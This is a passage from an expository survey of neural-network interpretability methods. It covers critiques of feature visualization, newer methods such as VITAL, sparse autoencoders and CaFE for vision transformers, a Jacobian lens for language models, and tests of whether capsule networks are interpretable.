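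The check may also put the visualizations at a disadvantage because it compares activations separately at each position in a channel. Two pictures can get a low correlation because they show paws in different places. This also affects photographs of the same class, which makes the comparison fairer. But conventional visualizations often repeat a pattern across the whole image, and comparing channel averages might find more similarity.

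### Exploring and confirming

Many researchers never rely on feature visualizations alone. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the method would never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself, and they compared their images with photographs. This answers part of the criticism, since a second method can expose a mistaken reading of the images, but only if the two methods have different weaknesses. A synthesized cow on grass and nine photographs of cows on grass would all support the same wrong conclusion, whereas a photograph of a cow on a beach could correct it.

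Geirhos and colleagues also recommend combining visualizations with photographs from a dataset, but they warn that even the combination may be unreliable because others have shown how to manipulate the choice of photographs too. This matters most when the network's builder has a reason to mislead the person inspecting it, so Geirhos and colleagues advise regulators and other outside auditors not to rely on feature visualizations of models that someone else trained.

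In their poster for ICML 2024, a machine-learning conference, Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualization for exploration and for generating hypotheses, but not for confirming them. Under this advice, a researcher could look at an image to get an idea of what a unit might respond to, but would not treat the image as evidence that the idea is correct.

Synthesized pictures suggested that the captioning network associated birds with branches. The researchers confirmed this by erasing the bird from a real photograph, which left the caption unchanged. If the caption had changed, they would have had to give up the idea, however convincing the pictures looked.

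The advice is sound even if the proofs turn out to have little bearing on typical trained networks. A misleading image wastes some of a researcher's time if an experiment follows, but it can lead to a false conclusion if nobody tests it.

### Methods that keep closer to photographs

Geirhos and colleagues see two ways to make visualizations more reliable. Researchers can move away from pure activation maximization, or they can build networks whose units obey known constraints, an idea that also motivates some claims about capsule networks. Several new methods change how the images are made.

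*Feature Accentuation* responds directly to the processing check. Its method starts from a photograph $x_0$ instead of noise and maximizes

$$a(x) - \lambda \lVert A(x) - A(x_0) \rVert$$

where $A(x)$ is the list of activations in a chosen layer and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The image can change to raise the unit's activation, but it loses points if its activations in that layer move away from those of the photograph. At each step, the program applies the same random crops to both images before comparing them.

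With a suitable penalty, the resulting images pass the check. On average, their activations are closer to those of photographs of the class than the photographs' activations are to one another. This clearly improves on conventional visualizations, but the penalty directly favors similar activations, so good scores are partly built into the method. The images can also mislead by showing features that the network did not detect in the original photograph. For example, raising the "school bus" score of an iguana photograph adds features of a bus. The researchers therefore recommend covering the parts of the result that had little effect on the unit in the original photograph.

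The method in *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) changes a synthesized image until the activations in each channel have the same distribution as in a set of reference photographs, rather than maximizing an activation. Suppose a channel has activations of 0, 2 and 9 at three positions in the reference photographs and 5, 1 and 3 in the new image. The program sorts both lists and pairs them by rank, then changes the image to move the 5 toward 9, the 3 toward 2 and the 1 toward 0. This discourages an image full of repeated eyes, because photographs rarely have high activations everywhere. For hidden units, the program also weights each activation by its estimated contribution to the unit, so that background grass doesn't appear in the picture of a beak detector.

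VITAL produced much more recognizable pictures for three CNNs and two vision transformers. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, correctly classified 67 percent of the VITAL images made from a ResNet-50, 69 percent of real photographs, and 7 percent of images made with Olah and colleagues' Fourier method. In a study, 58 participants also rated VITAL images higher and described their classes more accurately.

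These results concern recognition, not the prediction of activations for new photographs. The processing check would also be a weak test of VITAL, because VITAL matches the activations of photographs, which is close to what the check measures. VITAL also depends on its reference photographs. If they all show cows on grass, only the estimated contributions can keep an irrelevant cow or patch of grass out of the generated image, and those estimates can be wrong.

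*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) explores how far an image can change while a unit's activation stays high, rather than making the peak look more natural. This addresses some of what the peak leaves undetermined, because it can distinguish units with the same extremes. The lowest input that keeps 66 percent of the maximum activation is 0.66 for the unit that computes $x$ and about 0.98 for the unit that computes $x^{20}$.

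The method, called Stretch-and-Squeeze, starts from random codes and uses a trained generator to turn them into images. An evolutionary algorithm, which doesn't need gradients, then searches for images that differ as much as possible from the unit's preferred image but produce nearly the same activation. The difference can be measured in the pixels or in the activations of an earlier layer. In a ResNet-50, the pixel version mainly changed brightness and contrast, while the versions for middle and late layers mainly changed texture and pose.

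For 77 class units in a ResNet-50 trained to resist misleading changes, the pixel version lowered the activation by an average of 34 percent from its peak. Tausani and colleagues consider this a minor drop, but it means the changes still affected the units. Some details may also come from the generator instead of the unit. And because the search is designed to stay near the peak activation, it provides little information about the moderate activations that ordinary photographs often produce.

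## Units and images in transformers and language models

Activation maximization needs only a gradient, so it works on vision transformers as well as CNNs. But a researcher can compare the resulting images only if the units play similar roles in their networks, both searches use the same kind of input, and the regularizer constrains both searches in the same way. Otherwise, the images may differ even if the networks have learned the same thing.

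### How attention mixes patches

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. ViT-B/16, a widely used version, splits a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and each token has 768 numbers. It also adds a class token, which starts out the same for every image, then combines information from the patches and is used to classify the image.

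Each layer updates the tokens in two steps. In the attention step, every token takes in information from all the tokens. A small network then processes each token separately. Both steps add their results to the token instead of replacing it, so the token is a running total, called the residual stream.

In simplified form, attention adds this sum to token $i$:

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij} V x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is token $j$, $V$ is a matrix of trained weights, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s information that comes from token $j$. The shares for each token add up to 1, and the network recalculates them for every image.

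As a result, a patch can have a high activation because of something elsewhere in the picture. Suppose one patch shows spilled pills and has a value of 10 for "pills", while a patch of floor has 0. If the floor patch gets 80 percent of its information from the pill patch, attention adds 8 to it. If the pill patch gets only 20 percent from itself, attention adds 2. A unit that reads these added values has its highest activation on the floor.

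The position of a high activation is usually a better guide to the part of the image that caused it in a CNN than in a transformer. Receptive fields in a CNN's deep layers can cover the whole image, but Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) note in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* that the pixels with real influence tend to lie in a much smaller area. A transformer's class token has no position in the image.

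### Neurons and directions

Any of the 768 numbers that represent a token could be the unit to visualize. However, neurons that respond to several unrelated things are more common in vision transformers than in CNNs, according to *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*.

A feature may instead be a direction, which is a combination of many neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations $(h_1, h_2)$ are (0.6, 0.8) for a photograph of a dog and (0.8, −0.6) for one of a car. The first neuron is fairly active for both, but someone who maximized it might get a picture of a car and call the neuron a car detector. The sum $0.6h_1 + 0.8h_2$ is 1 for the dog and 0 for the car. This sum is also a unit, and the loop can maximize it.

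Two neurons have room for only two directions at right angles, such as one for dogs and one for cars. If the network also represents boats, the boat direction must overlap with at least one of these, so a boat will slightly change the reading for dogs or cars. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) use the term superposition for this situation, in which a network encodes more features than it has dimensions and different concepts share the same activations.

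To find such directions, a sparse autoencoder turns a list of activations $h$ into a longer list of features $z$ and then tries to rebuild the original activations:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

$W_e$ and $W_d$ are grids of weights, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are constants. Training adjusts all of them to minimize

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|$$

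The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activations. The second penalizes active features, so most features are zero for any given input. Suppose every feature direction has length 1. For the car photograph, an autoencoder could use one feature for each neuron, with values of 0.8 and 0.6 and a total of 1.4. A single feature along the car direction rebuilds the same activations with a value of 1, so the penalty favors it. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the few largest features.

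### What sparse autoencoders have found in vision transformers

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, researchers hand-labeled about 6,600 features from all layers of three vision transformers, the largest such set described here. They also rated neurons and features without knowing which was which, and found the features easier to interpret in every layer. The 16 participants in the user study agreed, though none of these ratings tested predictions.

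Early features mostly responded to color and lines, and later ones to objects and their parts, as in CNNs. Features in the middle layers were harder to interpret. One type responded to the narrow space between two objects.

The study also traced how features combine. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the most important features in the early layers were those for green. Features for round shapes followed in layer 6, features for round fruit in layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9. Circuits built from features accounted for 94 percent of the class score on the study's measure, compared with 61 percent for circuits built from neurons by the same procedure.

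An intervention provides stronger evidence than the labels do. The "freight car" class depended partly on a graffiti feature, because freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti. When the researchers switched off such misleading features, the model got better at distinguishing pictures of a class from pictures that contained only the misleading object (its score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect). Its ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also treats features as hypotheses to test in controlled experiments.

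Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, applied activation maximization to a sparse autoencoder feature in a ResNet-18 trained to recognize ten kinds of object. The image developed from noise into circles and then into objects with the dimpled texture of a golf ball. Another feature, for towers, was active for both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. When Flovik suppressed this feature, the network got worse at recognizing petrol pumps but hardly any worse at churches, a difference that a picture of a tower could not have revealed.

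Flovik repeated the main analyses on ViT-B/16, but the autoencoder's input was the class token rather than the average over all positions used for the ResNet. Unlike that average, the class token can weight some patches more than others. Both are standard summaries of an image, so the choice is reasonable, but they are only roughly comparable as units.

Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) warn in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* that sparse autoencoders can produce different features from one training run to the next, split one concept among several features, or mix several concepts in one. Some features have no meaning a person would recognize. They therefore call what the autoencoders find "candidate features". They also found that the layer where a feature is easiest to detect can move during training, so features in layer 5 of one network may correspond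 to features in layer 3 of another.

The rebuilt activations are also incomplete. In the study of 6,600 features, autoencoders were allowed to leave up to 15 percent of the variation in the activations unexplained. Each autoencoder also normally covers only one layer. Chatzoudis and colleagues instead use cross-layer transcoders, which rebuild part of a layer's output from features in that layer and all earlier ones. In two versions of CLIP, these typically captured 89 to 95 percent of the variation.

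To compare a CNN with a transformer, a researcher would have to train an autoencoder on each. Differences between the two autoencoders could then look like differences between the networks.

### Finding the patches that cause an activation

A common way to interpret a feature in a vision transformer is to look at the patches where its activation is highest. Because attention mixes information between patches, this can mislabel the feature. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a feature that was most active on a patch of background floor. The paper's method, CaFE, traced the activation back through the network to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The feature was active only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face, and the researchers named it "Despair".

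CaFE starts from a feature's activation and works backward through the autoencoder and the transformer, giving every input patch a score for its contribution. The researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each layer of a large CLIP vision transformer, using 500 million image patches. They then checked the scores with an insertion test:

1. Start with a blank image.
2. Add patches from the original photograph, beginning with the one that has the highest score.
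3. After each addition, measure how much of the feature's original activation has returned.
4. Repeat the test, this time adding the patches with the highest activation first.

In layers throughout the network, the activation returned faster with CaFE's order. The advantage was small for features that were already active in the right place.

To estimate how often position is misleading, Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer and counted those whose most active patches did not match the patches that caused the activation. Before layer 9 such features were rare, and all of them belonged to the class token. The share peaked at about 14 percent in layer 22. The estimate is rough because it rests on about 14 features and, as the researchers acknowledge, on subjective judgment. It still suggests that position is a good guide for most features, even late in the network.

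The insertion test doesn't fully justify the word "causal" in CaFE's name. It shows that certain patches are enough to restore an activation, but not that they are necessary. A few patches on a blank background are also unlike any photograph the network normally receives. In their 2026 extension of the work, Kim and the same two colleagues call the test a proxy and rename the method "Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation".

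That paper describes a feature in layer 22 that was hard to interpret from position alone, because it was active at seemingly arbitrary places in the photographs that activated it most. The contributing patches showed three round objects in the first photograph, two dogs and a person in the second, and a ball with the digit 3 in the third. The researchers concluded that the feature represents "three".

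These cases also affect the click test by Colin and colleagues, in which people click where they think a feature is active. Someone who understood "Despair" perfectly would click on the pills and could get a low score, because the feature is active on the floor.

Kim and colleagues propose using the list of all activations at one position as a unit for both transformers and CNNs. This list is a token in a transformer and a column through all the channels in a CNN. However, they calculate the contributions of input pixels with a different method for each architecture, so a difference between the resulting maps could still come from the methods.

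### Regularizers and the patch grid

The regularizers that worked for older CNNs work less well for vision transformers. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used Olah and colleagues' Fourier method to make images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The images for a vision transformer contained much more fine detail than photographs do. Fel and colleagues did not see this excess detail in older CNNs such as VGG, and adding more random shifts and rotations did not fix it.

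Their own method, MACO, separates the strength of each wave in an image from its position. It fixes the strength of every wave at its average over ImageNet photographs and lets the loop change only the positions:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\,e^{i\varphi}\big)$$

Here $r$ holds the fixed strengths of the waves, $\varphi$ holds their adjustable positions, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds the waves up to make an image. The strengths are the same for every network, which makes comparisons fairer than settings tuned by eye for each network. But if a transformer's units respond more strongly to fine detail than a CNN's do, MACO's images will not show this difference.

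*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test of these images with 174 online participants, who saw a unit's visualizations and then chose between two new images. They did better with MACO than with the Fourier method. Overall, they found the vision transformer significantly harder to interpret than two CNNs, ResNet50 and VGG16. The units were single neurons, so this result could reflect a poor choice of unit for the transformer. The study suggests a similar experiment with directions, which could help test that possibility.

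CNNs and vision transformers both accept pixels, but their inputs are not fully comparable because the transformer divides the image into patches with fixed borders. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes a feature in the first layer that detects L-shaped corners. It is active only if the corner lines up with the patch grid, and not if it is split among several patches. A CNN's filter slides across the image, so it can detect the corner in many more positions.

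The same jitter settings would therefore affect the two networks differently. Olah and colleagues shifted their images by up to 16 pixels at each step, which is the width of a patch in ViT-B/16. These shifts would suppress a pattern that depends on the patch grid, even when the grid is part of what activates the feature. Without jitter, however, noise would be harder to remove.

### A study of three CNNs and a transformer

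*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applies the same procedure to three CNNs (MobileNet, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2) and one transformer, ViT-B/16. The optimization runs for 1,000 steps with Fourier parametrization and random transformations, and maximizes either a class score or a channel inside the network. A transformer has no channels in the CNN's sense, so the study combines the values of the same vector entry across all tokens.

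All four networks produced red and black spots for "ladybug" and orange and black wings for "monarch butterfly". MobileNet's pictures repeated small motifs, while the transformer's were more diffuse and abstract. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute the difference to local filters in the CNNs and attention in the transformer.

They judge success by looking at the pictures and describing them. They report no numerical score and no test of whether people can recognize the images or predict activations from them. They also knew which class each picture was for. Görgün and colleagues identify this as a source of bias in their own rating task, since anyone who knows the class label knows what the image should show.

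The comparison has other problems. ViT-B/16 has about 86 million weights, more than three times as many as the largest of the CNNs, so its size could explain the abstract pictures as well as attention could. Zhu and Cangelosi mention this possibility. Their Fourier method is also close to the one that gave Fel and colleagues too much fine detail in a transformer, so some of the textures they report in ViT-B/16's early layers may come from the method. They show only the first five of the transformer's twelve internal layers.

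In their most informative comparison, they changed photographs slightly to make each network give a wrong answer, such as "monarch butterfly" for a ladybug. The changes for the transformer formed a grid, which was absent or much weaker for ResNet50V2. They suspect that the transformer's division of images into patches is partly responsible. The study supports the claim that the loop runs on both architectures, but not that its pictures explain both equally well.

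### Why the loop doesn't work directly on text

The loop can't search a language model's input as it searches an image, because a word such as "cat" can't be changed by a small amount, as a pixel's brightness can. A language model reads a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, usually words or parts of words, and replaces each with a stored list of numbers.

Suppose the stored numbers are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog", and a unit computes $3x_1 + 4x_2$. Its activation is 3 for "cat" and 4 for "dog". Starting from "cat", a step of 0.1 along the gradient leads to (1.3, 0.4) and an activation of 5.5. No word has those numbers, and the nearest word is still "cat", so rounding to a real word undoes the step. The loop never reaches "dog", although "dog" activates the unit more.

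Trying every possible text is also impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ sequences of ten tokens. Programs can use the gradient to suggest promising token replacements and then test them one at a time. This search differs from the one over pixels and needs a different regularizer, since blurring a sentence makes no sense. Researchers more often look at existing texts that activate a unit, or examine its effect on the model's output.

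### Reading an activation as words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) introduces a method of the second kind, the Jacobian lens. It lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

The method starts with the residual stream at one layer and one position in the text. It calculates how a small change there would affect the final layer at that position and every later one. It then averages these effects over positions and 1,000 sample texts:

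$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average, which removes effects specific to one text. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ takes the place of all the later layers, and the model's ordinary output step then turns the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

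Each token's score amounts to a comparison of the activation with that token's direction. If the directions for "done" and "cat" are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), an activation of (1, 2) scores 2.2 for "done" and −0.4 for "cat", so "done" ranks higher on the list.

In one example, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model wrote only the count. The lens also showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer, along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness".

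A list of plausible words could mislead people as easily as a plausible picture, so the researchers also suppressed the representations that the lens identifies. The model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. This is evidence that the representations, as a group, matter to the model's work, but it doesn't confirm the interpretation of every word on every list.

The basic method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. The lens does not describe most of the model's features. Because the lens uses an average effect, it may also miss what an activation does in a particular text.

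A feature visualization shows an input that produces a high activation, whereas the lens shows what the activation tends to lead to. Pomerleau also had to look at effects on the output to understand one of ALVINN's hidden units. But the word "done" on a list doesn't show which part of the request produced the activation, and a picture of a tower doesn't show which classes depend on it.

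## Capsule networks and the claim that they explain themselves

Researchers look for the meaning of a unit in a CNN or a transformer only after training, whereas the designers of a capsule network decide in advance what its parts should represent. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017), Sabour, Frosst and Hinton describe CapsNet, a network in which each active capsule is meant to stand for an object or part of one, and the connections between capsules are meant to show which parts belong to which object. They compare the result to a parse tree, which divides a sentence into phrases and the phrases into words.

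If CapsNet worked this way, people could read the explanation of an output directly from the network, without synthesizing any images.

### From pixels to predictions

CapsNet starts with two convolutional layers, like a CNN. For an MNIST digit of 28 by 28 pixels, the first layer applies 256 filters of 9 by 9 weights, followed by a ReLU, and produces 256 feature maps of 20 by 20 numbers. The second layer moves its filters two positions at a time and produces 256 maps of 6 by 6. The network then groups these numbers into 6 · 6 · 32 = 1,152 primary capsules of eight numbers each. Each primary capsule depends on a patch of 17 by 17 pixels, more than a third of the image.

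The length of a capsule's output serves as a probability, so it has to stay below 1. A squashing function ensures this. If $s_j$ is the total input to capsule $j$, its output is

$$v_j = \frac{\lVert s_j\rVert^2}{1+\lVert s_j\rVert^2}\,\frac{s_j}{\lVert s_j\rVert}$$

The second fraction keeps the direction of $s_j$, and the first sets the new length. A vector of length 0.1 shrinks to about 0.01, one of length 1 to 0.5, and one of length 10 to about 0.99.

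The next layer has ten digit capsules, one for each digit, with 16 numbers each. Every primary capsule makes a prediction for every digit capsule by multiplying its own output $u_i$ by a grid of trained weights:

$$\hat{u}_{j|i} = W_{ij}\,u_i$$

Suppose a capsule in another network detects a nose, and its vector records a tilt of 20 degrees to the left. The capsule can predict that the face, if there is one, has the same tilt. A capsule for an eye makes its own prediction about the face, and if the two predictions match, the nose and the eye probably belong to the same face. CapsNet has a 16 by 8 grid of weights for each of its 11,520 pairs of capsules, or about 1.5 million weights in total.

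### Dynamic routing

A digit capsule's total input is a weighted sum of the predictions it receives:

$$s_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat{u}_{j|i}$$

The routing weight $c_{ij}$ is the share of its output that lower capsule $i$ sends to higher capsule $j$. The shares that leave one lower capsule add up to 1. Training doesn't fix them. As *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (2024) notes, the network works them out for each image, at test time as well as in training:

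1. Set a score $b_{ij}$ to 0 for every pair of capsules.
2. Turn each lower capsule's scores into shares with softmax.
3. Compute the higher capsules' total inputs from these shares and squash them.
4. Add the agreement $v_j \cdot \hat{u}_{j|i}$ to each score.
5. Repeat from step 2. Sabour and colleagues recommend three passes.

The dot in step 4 means multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the products. The result is large when both vectors are long and point the same way.

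In a small example, two lower capsules feed two higher ones, A and B. Both lower capsules predict (1, 0) for A. One predicts (0, 1) for B and the other predicts (0, −1). In the first pass, each lower capsule sends half of its output to A and half to B. A's total input is 0.5 · (1, 0) + 0.5 · (1, 0) = (1, 0), which squashing shortens to (0.5, 0). The predictions for B cancel out, so B's length is 0.

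Both lower capsules have an agreement of 0.5 with A and 0 with B. Softmax turns these scores into shares of about 0.62 and 0.38. A's total input grows to about (1.24, 0), and the length of its output grows to 0.61. B still receives equal and opposite predictions, so its output stays at 0.

| Pass | Share sent to A | Length of A | Length of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0 |
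| 3 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |

### The margin loss and the reconstruction network

CapsNet's answer is the digit whose capsule has the longest output. Training therefore has to make the correct capsule long and the others short, which is the purpose of the margin loss. For digit $k$, it is

$$L_k = T_k \max(0,\ 0.9 - \lVert v_k\rVert)^2 + 0.5\,(1-T_k)\max(0,\ \lVert v_k\rVert - 0.1)^2$$

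where $T_k$ is 1 if the image contains the digit and 0 if it doesn't. If the image shows a 3 and the capsule for 3 has a length of 0.7, the loss for that capsule is 0.2² = 0.04. If the capsule for 5 has a length of 0.3, it adds 0.5 · 0.2² = 0.02. The lengths don't have to add up to 1 as softmax probabilities do, so CapsNet can report two digits in one image.

During training, a reconstruction network also learns to redraw the image from the 16 numbers of the correct digit capsule, with all the other capsules set to zero. The network has three fully connected layers. The reconstruction loss is the sum of the squared differences between the redrawn and real pixels. Sabour and colleagues multiply it by 0.0005 to keep it from dominating the margin loss.

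The margin loss depends only on the lengths of the digit capsules. The reconstruction loss trains their directions to record how thick, wide or slanted a digit is, since the reconstruction network can't redraw the digit without that information.

### What people mean by an interpretable capsule network

The claim that capsule networks explain themselves combines three separate claims:

1. Each capsule stands for one entity, such as a digit or a stroke.
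2. A capsule's dimensions, the separate numbers in its vector, stand for properties such as thickness or slant.
3. The routing weights show which parts made up which whole.

Researchers accepted the general claim early. In February 2018, months after CapsNet appeared, Zhang and Zhu's survey *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* listed capsule networks among approaches to building explainable models. The claim was still current in 2025, when El-Shimy, Zantout and colleagues wrote in *Self-Supervised Learning for Pre-training Capsule Networks*, a study of classifying polyps in colon images, that capsule networks "are considered inherently interpretable". They attribute this to dynamic routing and the way capsules recover an object's properties from its image. Both are features of the design, so they give reason to expect a capsule network to be interpretable, but researchers still have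 to check whether a trained one is.

### Capsules as entities

Each digit capsule has a known meaning because the margin loss assigns it a label. The same is true of the class units in an ordinary CNN, so this gives CapsNet no advantage.

Sabour and colleagues offer better evidence from images of two digits whose bounding boxes overlapped by 80 percent on average. The reconstruction network redrew each digit separately from its own capsule, even where both digits covered the same pixels. When the researchers tried to make it redraw a 7 from an image of a 5 and a 0, it could not. Apparently, each capsule had picked up the strokes of its own digit, and the capsule for 7 had not picked up strokes from the 5 or the 0. These are a few selected examples, but they show more than a class score could.

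CapsNet's designers acknowledge that it assumes at most one instance of an entity at each location, so its single capsule for the digit 3 can't represent two 3s.

The primary capsules have no labels, and the 2017 demonstrations all concern digit capsules. None of the demonstrations shows that a primary capsule represents a stroke, a corner or any other part a person would recognize.

### Dimensions as properties

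To find out what the dimensions represent, Sabour and colleagues changed a digit capsule's 16 numbers one at a time, by up to 0.25 in either direction in steps of 0.05, and had the reconstruction network redraw the digit at each step. One dimension almost always controlled the digit's width. Others controlled stroke thickness or a detail of one digit, such as the size of the loop in a 6. Some mixed properties, such as scale and thickness, or width and position.

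The mixing is unsurprising, because neither loss favors a separate dimension for each property. Suppose a capsule with two numbers stores width in the first and slant in the second. If we rotate its output and all the predictions for it by 45 degrees, and reverse the rotation in the first layer of the reconstruction network, each number then mixes width with slant. Every length and agreement stays the same, as do the answer and the redrawn digit, so both losses are unchanged.

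The demonstration also does little to explain why CapsNet chose a label. The dimensions can describe how someone wrote a 5, but CapsNet chooses the label using only the capsule's length, and a thickness value of 0.3 adds exactly as much to that length as a value of −0.3.

The properties become harder to separate when capsules have fewer dimensions. In *Improved Explainability of Capsule Networks*, Shahroudnejad, Mohammadi and Plataniotis (2018) trained a version of CapsNet with only two dimensions in each digit capsule. When they varied these dimensions, the thickness and shape of the digits changed together.

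*iCaps* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tries to fix two defects of ordinary class capsules, the capsules in the last layer. These capsules contain information irrelevant to the classification, and they can store one concept in several dimensions, possibly with different values.

iCaps addresses the irrelevant information by splitting its description of an image into a class capsule and a remainder. During training, a generator makes a new image from the class capsule of one image and the remainder of an image from another class. The new image must still get the class capsule's label, so the capsule has to contain everything that matters to the label. Jung and colleagues imagine a classifier that distinguishes men from women in photographs where most of the men wear suits. The suit would belong in the class capsule because it helps the classifier, and a person inspecting the capsule might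 notice that the classifier relies on clothing.

To discourage overlapping concepts, the generator makes two images that differ in only one dimension of the class capsule, and another network has to identify which dimension changed. This rewards dimensions with clearly different effects, but it doesn't guarantee that each has a simple meaning. For example, one dimension could make a digit wider and more slanted, while another could make it wider and less slanted. Their effects would be easy to tell apart, but each would mix two properties.

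The results table in *iCaps* is less favorable than the abstract, which reports that the improvement does not reduce accuracy. On SVHN, a collection of house numbers, iCaps reached 92.0 percent accuracy, compared with 97.1 percent for DeepCaps, the capsule network on which it builds. It was also slightly less accurate on MNIST (99.2 against 99.7 percent), but more accurate on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces (98.4 against 97.4 percent). Even if every dimension had a clear meaning, iCaps would support only the claim about properties, because its remedies don't change what the routing weights show.

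### Routing weights as explanations

Shahroudnejad and colleagues argue that dynamic routing produces an explanation as a by-product. Lower capsules whose predictions for a higher capsule agree send it more of their output, while irrelevant capsules send it almost none. The strong connections that remain form a "relevance path" from the parts to the whole. Other methods have to trace an output backward through the network to find such a path, but a capsule network would already contain it after producing its output.

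In their example, five lower capsules indicate with high probability that the parts of a face are present, but the face capsule is short because the lower capsules' prediction vectors disagree about the face's properties. This might happen if the picture showed the features in scrambled positions. A person could then say why the network had not found a face, which is the kind of explanation that critics of black boxes ask for.

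The face is an invented example, though, and the MNIST experiments don't test the path. In one experiment, Shahroudnejad and colleagues examined the errors among 1,000 test digits and found that the true digit's capsule was the second longest in all but one error. This is useful when checking an error, but a CNN's class scores also provide a second choice.

The routing weights, or shares, are also easy to misread. Shahroudnejad and colleagues write that the shares arriving at each class capsule add up to 1, but in CapsNet the shares leaving each lower capsule add up to 1. A share of 0.9 therefore means that the lower capsule sends nearly all of its output to one digit, not that the digit gets nearly all of its input from that capsule. If the capsule's prediction has a length of only 0.05, it contributes 0.9 · 0.05 = 0.045. Another capsule with a share of 0.4 and a prediction of length 1 contributes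 0.4, almost nine times as much. A diagram showing only the shares would mislead readers about which capsule contributed more.

### A direct test of the parse tree

Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, tested whether a parse tree forms. They trained 121 network architectures, 81 on MNIST digits for testing on affNIST and 40 on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. The networks had one to eight routing layers. The original CapsNet has only one, from primary capsules to digits, so its tree can't have intermediate levels.

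In a useful parse tree, the connections depend on the image. A capsule for a vertical stroke should send its output toward 4 in one image and toward 9 in another. To measure this, the researchers recorded the shares that one capsule sent to each of $n$ targets over many images and calculated the standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each share, which is 0 if the share never changes. The capsule's routing diversity is

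$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\sigma_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)}}$$

The denominator is the standard deviation under "perfect routing", in which a capsule sends everything to a single target each time and uses all the targets equally often. Perfect routing has a $D$ of 1. Multiplying $D$ by $n$ gives an estimate of how many targets the capsule really chooses among.

With two targets, the denominator is 0.5. A capsule that sends everything to A for half the images and everything to B for the rest has a $D$ of 1. If it sends A 0.6 of its output for half the images and 0.4 for the rest, the standard deviation is 0.1 and $D$ is 0.2. If it always sends 0.9 to A, $D$ is 0, even if that connection looks strong in a diagram.

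The main results come from ten training runs of a network with five capsule layers and four routing layers between them:

| Capsule layer | Living capsules | Routing diversity $D$ | Estimated number of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 of 16 | 0.30 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 14.9 of 16 | 0.25 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 7.0 of 16 | 0.30 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 5.9 of 16 | 0.38 | 3.78 |
| 5 (digits) | 10 of 10 | – | – |

A capsule is living unless its length is close to zero for practically every image. Mitterreiter and colleagues conclude from the values below two that the routing in the middle layers is almost static, meaning that once a capsule is active, its route is mostly settled. They attribute the greater variety in the last step to the margin loss, which acts directly on the digit capsules.

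This counts against the claim that routing weights show which parts made up which whole. An explanation of why one image is a 4 has to differ from an explanation of why another is a 9. If the weights hardly change between the two images, they describe the network in general and explain little about either image.

Perfect routing is a demanding standard, however, because even a correct parse tree would contain some fixed connections. A capsule for noses, for example, should always send its output to the face capsule. The values of $D$ are about the same in the middle layers as in the first layer, and the estimated number of targets is much lower in the middle layers mainly because few capsules in the next layer are alive. "Almost static" is therefore a little strong for the routing itself, but the loss of capsules is just as damaging to the parse tree. With about six living capsules, the fourth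 layer can't have a separate one for each of the ten digits, let alone for each of their parts.

The capsules die because the gradient of the loss with respect to a capsule's weights is proportional to its activity, and the gradient with respect to its activity is proportional to its weights. If both the weights and the activity become small, training hardly changes either. The researchers observed that a dead capsule never became active again. This does not happen to digit capsules, because the margin loss acts on them directly.

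All 16 primary capsules were active for every image, so none of them can represent a part that some digits have and others lack. This weakens the claim that each capsule represents one entity. An earlier study by Rawlinson and others, cited by Mitterreiter and colleagues, also weakens this claim, because it found that capsules don't specialize without supervision.

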